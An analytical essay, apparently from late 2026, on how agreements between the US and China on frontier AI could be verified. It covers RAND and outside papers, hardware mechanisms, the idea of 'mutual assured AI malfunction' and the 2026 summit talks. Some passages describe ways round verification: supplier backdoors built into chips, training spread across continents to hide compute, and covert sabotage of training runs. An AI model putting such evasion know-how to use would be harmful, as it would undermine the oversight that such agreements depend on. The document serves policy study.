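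In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, University of Chester researcher Ansari (2026) used published work to rate 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. He found that those most needed for treaties, such as counting operations inside a chip and proving how a model was trained, were among the least mature. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

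Ansari argues that treaty hardware should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, because even a national laboratory would find it prohibitively expensive to alter thousands of chips. The hardware has to leave signs of tampering that an inspector could find later, much as IAEA safeguards do. This standard is more realistic but, like the tamper-evident chips that CNAS proposed for exports, it depends on inspectors having access to the chips. It also does little about an untrusted supplier, who could build a backdoor into every chip so that nobody would have to tamper with them afterwards. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states.

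He also describes a growing problem with searching for hidden data centers. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether this approach can keep up with frontier models. If it can, large sites will be a less reliable sign of where the important training is happening.

Chinese authors have since joined the discussion. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, has authors from the United States, China and elsewhere. They treat verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure as complementary. They consider some mechanisms more mature than others and want more research, testing and contact with public authorities and companies. Their agreement does not commit either government, but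 it shows that combining several kinds of evidence has supporters in both countries.

### Progress on the research list

Baker and colleagues listed eleven technical problems, as well as the need for funding, pilot programmes and tests by skilled attackers. Public evidence from 2026 shows some peripheral progress, but does not clearly show that researchers have solved any of the technical problems.

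In April, Ansari wrote that proof of training, and certificates strong enough to resist a state, were still at the research stage. He also wrote that Confidential Computing on AI chips did not yet work across several chips, though Nvidia planned to add this. He cited a 2024 design paper, so the limit may be out of date. In mid-2026, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter of the hardware developer Amodo, still listed network taps and power monitors among the tools that some schemes needed. Amodo has a commercial interest in that work, but the RAND authors had identified the same gaps.

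Ambitious inspections are not ready either. A paper on auditing frontier AI led by Brundage (2026) sets out four levels of assurance, and the top level includes short-notice visits, hardware checks and destructive testing of samples. According to Ansari, Brundage and his co-authors judged the highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Location checks were not on the list, although they have advanced more, as Nvidia's software shows. They could help a Verifier track declared chips, but not find chips that their owners never connect to the system.

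AI systems have become much better at proofs and software engineering since July 2025, which makes two ideas in the RAND paper more practical. The paper suggested that better automated provers could help engineers show mathematically that security software has no flaws, and that AI agents might inspect a rival's code and then have their memories wiped. A government would still need evidence that an AI inspector could withstand a state's attempts to deceive it.

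## 2025–2026: what RAND authors advise on agreements with China

The United States could follow most of RAND authors' advice on China without any of these inspections. Their strategy papers mainly recommend talks, pledges and precautions that the United States can take alone. Brundage, an outside contributor, makes the fullest case in those papers for verified rules.

### Nuclear locks as a precedent

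RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* argues that the United States may again gain by making a rival safer. Its example is the *permissive action link* (PAL), a device that blocks the use of a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

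Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want control over their weapons, so Americans did not have to rely on a Soviet promise to use the locks. According to the commentary, earlier contact between specialists helped the cooperation succeed, and a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, increasing the overall danger.

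AI safety technology has the same drawback, since a government may trust a more reliable system with riskier military tasks. It can also make AI more capable. For instance, a test of how well a model can hack can also be used to train models to hack. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. China's researchers would probably discover most of these techniques anyway, but according to the commentary, even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up.

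It therefore favours subjects further from the technology, such as risk management and incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from China's experience. Neither country would have to limit its AI, so there would be little to verify. If Beijing reported only some of its accidents, Washington would still know more than with no reports. Deliberately false reports would do more harm, particularly in a crisis.

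### Threats in place of an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain AI development without a treaty, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by secretly corrupting its training runs or physically attacking its data centers. Fear of sabotage would hold every state back, much as fear of retaliation discouraged nuclear attack.

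Three RAND researchers replied in March 2025 in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. They also saw no obvious point at which to attack, and did not expect intelligence on a rival's progress to be reliable enough to justify a war. They expected each side to watch the other obsessively, with a high risk of misreading what it saw. Michael Mazarr restated their main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

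The objection about intelligence is the most damaging, because MAIM still needs a form of verification. A government would have to judge how far a rival's project had advanced without declarations or inspections. An ambiguous finding might then lead to an attack, whereas under an agreement it might lead to a demand for more evidence.

### Outside authors on arms control

In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of five papers they had commissioned. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly AI that can match people at most valuable tasks. The six contributors disagree on several points. Karl Mueller was the only RAND researcher among them, and the editors made only light changes, so the volume does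 not state RAND's conclusions.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are the most sceptical about arms control. They place AI in a "dead zone", where two conditions together make an agreement very hard to verify. Military and civilian uses look almost identical, so inspectors must look closely to tell them apart. AI is also used so widely across a country's economy and armed forces that a close look would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it occupies a narrow set of dedicated facilities. They therefore think an agency modelled on the IAEA would not work for the large models on which other AI products depend.

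Baker and colleagues had been more hopeful two months earlier, partly because they considered a different kind of rule. A rule covering every training run above a certain size doesn't require anyone to decide which models are military, as a ban on military AI would. But checking compliance with either rule could expose secrets, and nobody has shown that the pass-or-fail tests Baker's team proposed could withstand a hostile state, so Vaynman and Volpe's objection still applies to any agreement signed soon.

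Their own proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military AI recognisable through watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to markets, or get help with the cost of compliance. The cartel would narrow the verification problem but not remove it, because a state that wanted to hide a military system would leave the marker off, and the other members would still need a way to find unmarked systems.

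Brundage, who also co-wrote the July 2025 verification paper, wants common safety standards, verification and incentives to comply. He expects the United States and China to find common ground on human oversight of AI, on protecting the most capable models from theft, and on keeping AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. But he thinks shared interests are not enough, because a party may disregard a standard when it sees an advantage in doing so. He would therefore track chips and account for most of their use, while accepting that nobody could police every small system.

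Brundage would make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance, which extends the 2024 idea of attaching security conditions to chip sales. This gives Washington leverage only while China wants the chips, and Beijing already restricts imports of the H200. His other incentives include tariffs, embargoes and, in extreme cases, military threats. He distinguishes these threats from a preemptive strike because they would follow the breach of a clearly defined standard. That distinction holds only if verification can show that a breach took place.

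Sarah Kreps suggests that chip tracking, hardware audits and patterns of energy use could let states signal what they are doing without opening their laboratories. Such signals may reveal a large project, but Brundage doubts that outside signals alone could show whether the work is civilian or military.

Mueller's paper is about deterring attacks on AI projects. He recommends a US–China dialogue on reducing risks, and advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, since a frightened rival is more likely to attack. He also considers rewards, which he thinks work best when they continue only while the other side behaves well. Unlike a dialogue, such rewards need verification, because the country giving them has to know how the other is behaving.

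### Restraint and resilience

By early 2026 Mazarr had developed an alternative to MAIM called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-related harm. He most emphasizes preparing society, through measures that range from stronger cybersecurity to disaster recovery.

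Neither country could verify the promise in advance, because it depends on the other's intentions. Mueller notes that small acts of sabotage can be hard to trace, so a victim might not be able to prove a violation. Mazarr accepts that trust is too low for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan is more robust than a pledge alone because a country with protected and duplicated data centers would lose less if the pledge failed.

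The plan rests on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither country gains a sudden, complete advantage. He concedes that a single decisive threshold could change the situation. The plan also conflicts with verification, because two of the protections he lists for American AI, hiding and dispersing parts of the infrastructure, would make it harder for a Chinese inspector to establish that the United States had no undeclared data center. Mueller describes a related trade-off, in which a country cannot make itself as safe as possible from attack while also reassuring its rival by remaining vulnerable.

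Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go further towards self-reliance in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, an Expert Insights paper published in April. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They say their strategy does not restrict the pace of progress. The United States could adopt it whatever China did, so there would be nothing to verify, but it would also do nothing to slow a dangerous project in either country.

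A RAND paper from May 2026 discusses how to prepare for cooperation that may become possible later. According to a summary on the public discussion site Society Speaks (*Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security*, 2026), the author assumes that keeping this option open serves American interests and proposes five lines of effort to do so. Such planning commits neither country to a limit, though an agreement that resulted from it might need verification.

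### When a limit needs verification

Baker and colleagues argued that verification might matter because a country that complies with an agreement can end up worse off than if it had never agreed, if the other country secretly carries on. They concluded only that governments might have to cooperate to deal with some of the dangers of frontier AI, and that such cooperation might need verification. They did not claim that a limit means nothing unless someone can verify it.

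A simple calculation, which does not come from RAND, shows where the stronger claim fails. Suppose that a limit brings the United States a benefit *B* if China complies and a loss *C* if China cheats, both compared with having no agreement. If *p* is the chance that China cheats, the limit is worth accepting on average when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

If the loss would be nine times the benefit, Washington should accept only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 10%. If the two are equal, the chance need only be below 50%. China faces the same calculation about the United States. Even imperfect verification can help by discouraging cheating, which lowers *p*, or by exposing it early, which lowers *C*. Verification hardly matters if a country loses nothing by keeping to a measure while the other side cheats.

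Much then depends on how large *C* is. In the 2025 volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, a country that kept to a limit while its rival cheated might suffer economically, but it would still be very dangerous to invade. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that sole possession of superintelligence would be overwhelming, which would make *C* enormous and require near-certain verification. Inspection technology can't settle this disagreement, but how good it has to be depends on who is right.

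Some measures easily pass the test. For example, a company that protects a dangerous model from theft keeps it from terrorists whether or not its foreign rivals do the same. Brundage points out that the United States and China would, on the whole, each prefer the other to have strong nuclear security. The same reasoning could support a shared minimum standard for protecting AI models, although each government would still be tempted to spy on the other.

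The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder case because it bans a whole class of weapons without a formal inspection system. The Soviet Union blatantly violated it. Even so, Brundage thinks norms against these weapons have at least slowed their spread to smaller states and non-state groups. An unverified limit can therefore be useful against some actors but fail against the most important rival. A cap on frontier training runs would mainly target one such rival, so the Soviet violation should weigh heavily against accepting a cap without verification.

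Outside RAND, analysts disagree about how much to attempt before verification is ready. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, favours talking to China but not signing any agreements. This avoids the risk that only one side complies, but it also gives up any restraint an imperfect agreement might bring. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between government technical experts on how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models. These would not be negotiations, and any "red lines" or restrictions on releasing models would come only after the two sides had built some trust. The January 2025 RAND commentary advised more caution on technical subjects because of what China might learn.

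Wagman, by contrast, thinks a pact is possible without trust, but only if it relies on verification or contains only measures that each side would want to keep anyway. Shih and colleagues see verification more as a way to widen the range of subjects on which the two countries can cooperate than as a precondition for cooperation.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in the South China Morning Post article *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told the newspaper that the talks could give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies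 able to evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they learn.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out the more ambitious aim of a pause before the next summit. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, because "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. This is the argument about one-sided restraint, but Bessent treated China's refusal as a fact, while a verified agreement would be an attempt to change it. The think tank urged the administration to discuss the pace of AI development with Beijing anyway, and suggested that the two countries define in advance what kind of threat would lead them to slow down.

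Later that month, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. After the Washington summit, both governments said they would set up a channel for such incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders reached no formal AI agreement. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

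The channel closely matches what the RAND commentary had recommended 20 months earlier, although there is no public evidence that the commentary influenced it. RAND appears not to have published a commentary on the 2026 talks, but its researchers continued to write about related subjects. In July, RAND (2026) published a paper by Jackson on resilience to AI accidents and misuse as a national advantage. A country can pursue such resilience without any agreement.

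Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, ChinaTechNews.com reported. After the meeting, he announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, President Biden and Xi had accepted a narrower principle, that humans should control nuclear weapons.

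According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the new understanding will work or announced any means of verifying it. Verification would be unusually difficult because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look the same as one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second. Both countries have a reason to comply in peacetime, since neither wants to lose control of its weapons. That reason could weaken in a war, when waiting for a person to decide might mean losing to a faster opponent. Brundage predicted in 2025 that competition would push armed forces towards automation for this reason. Trump and Xi will have another chance to add detail in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
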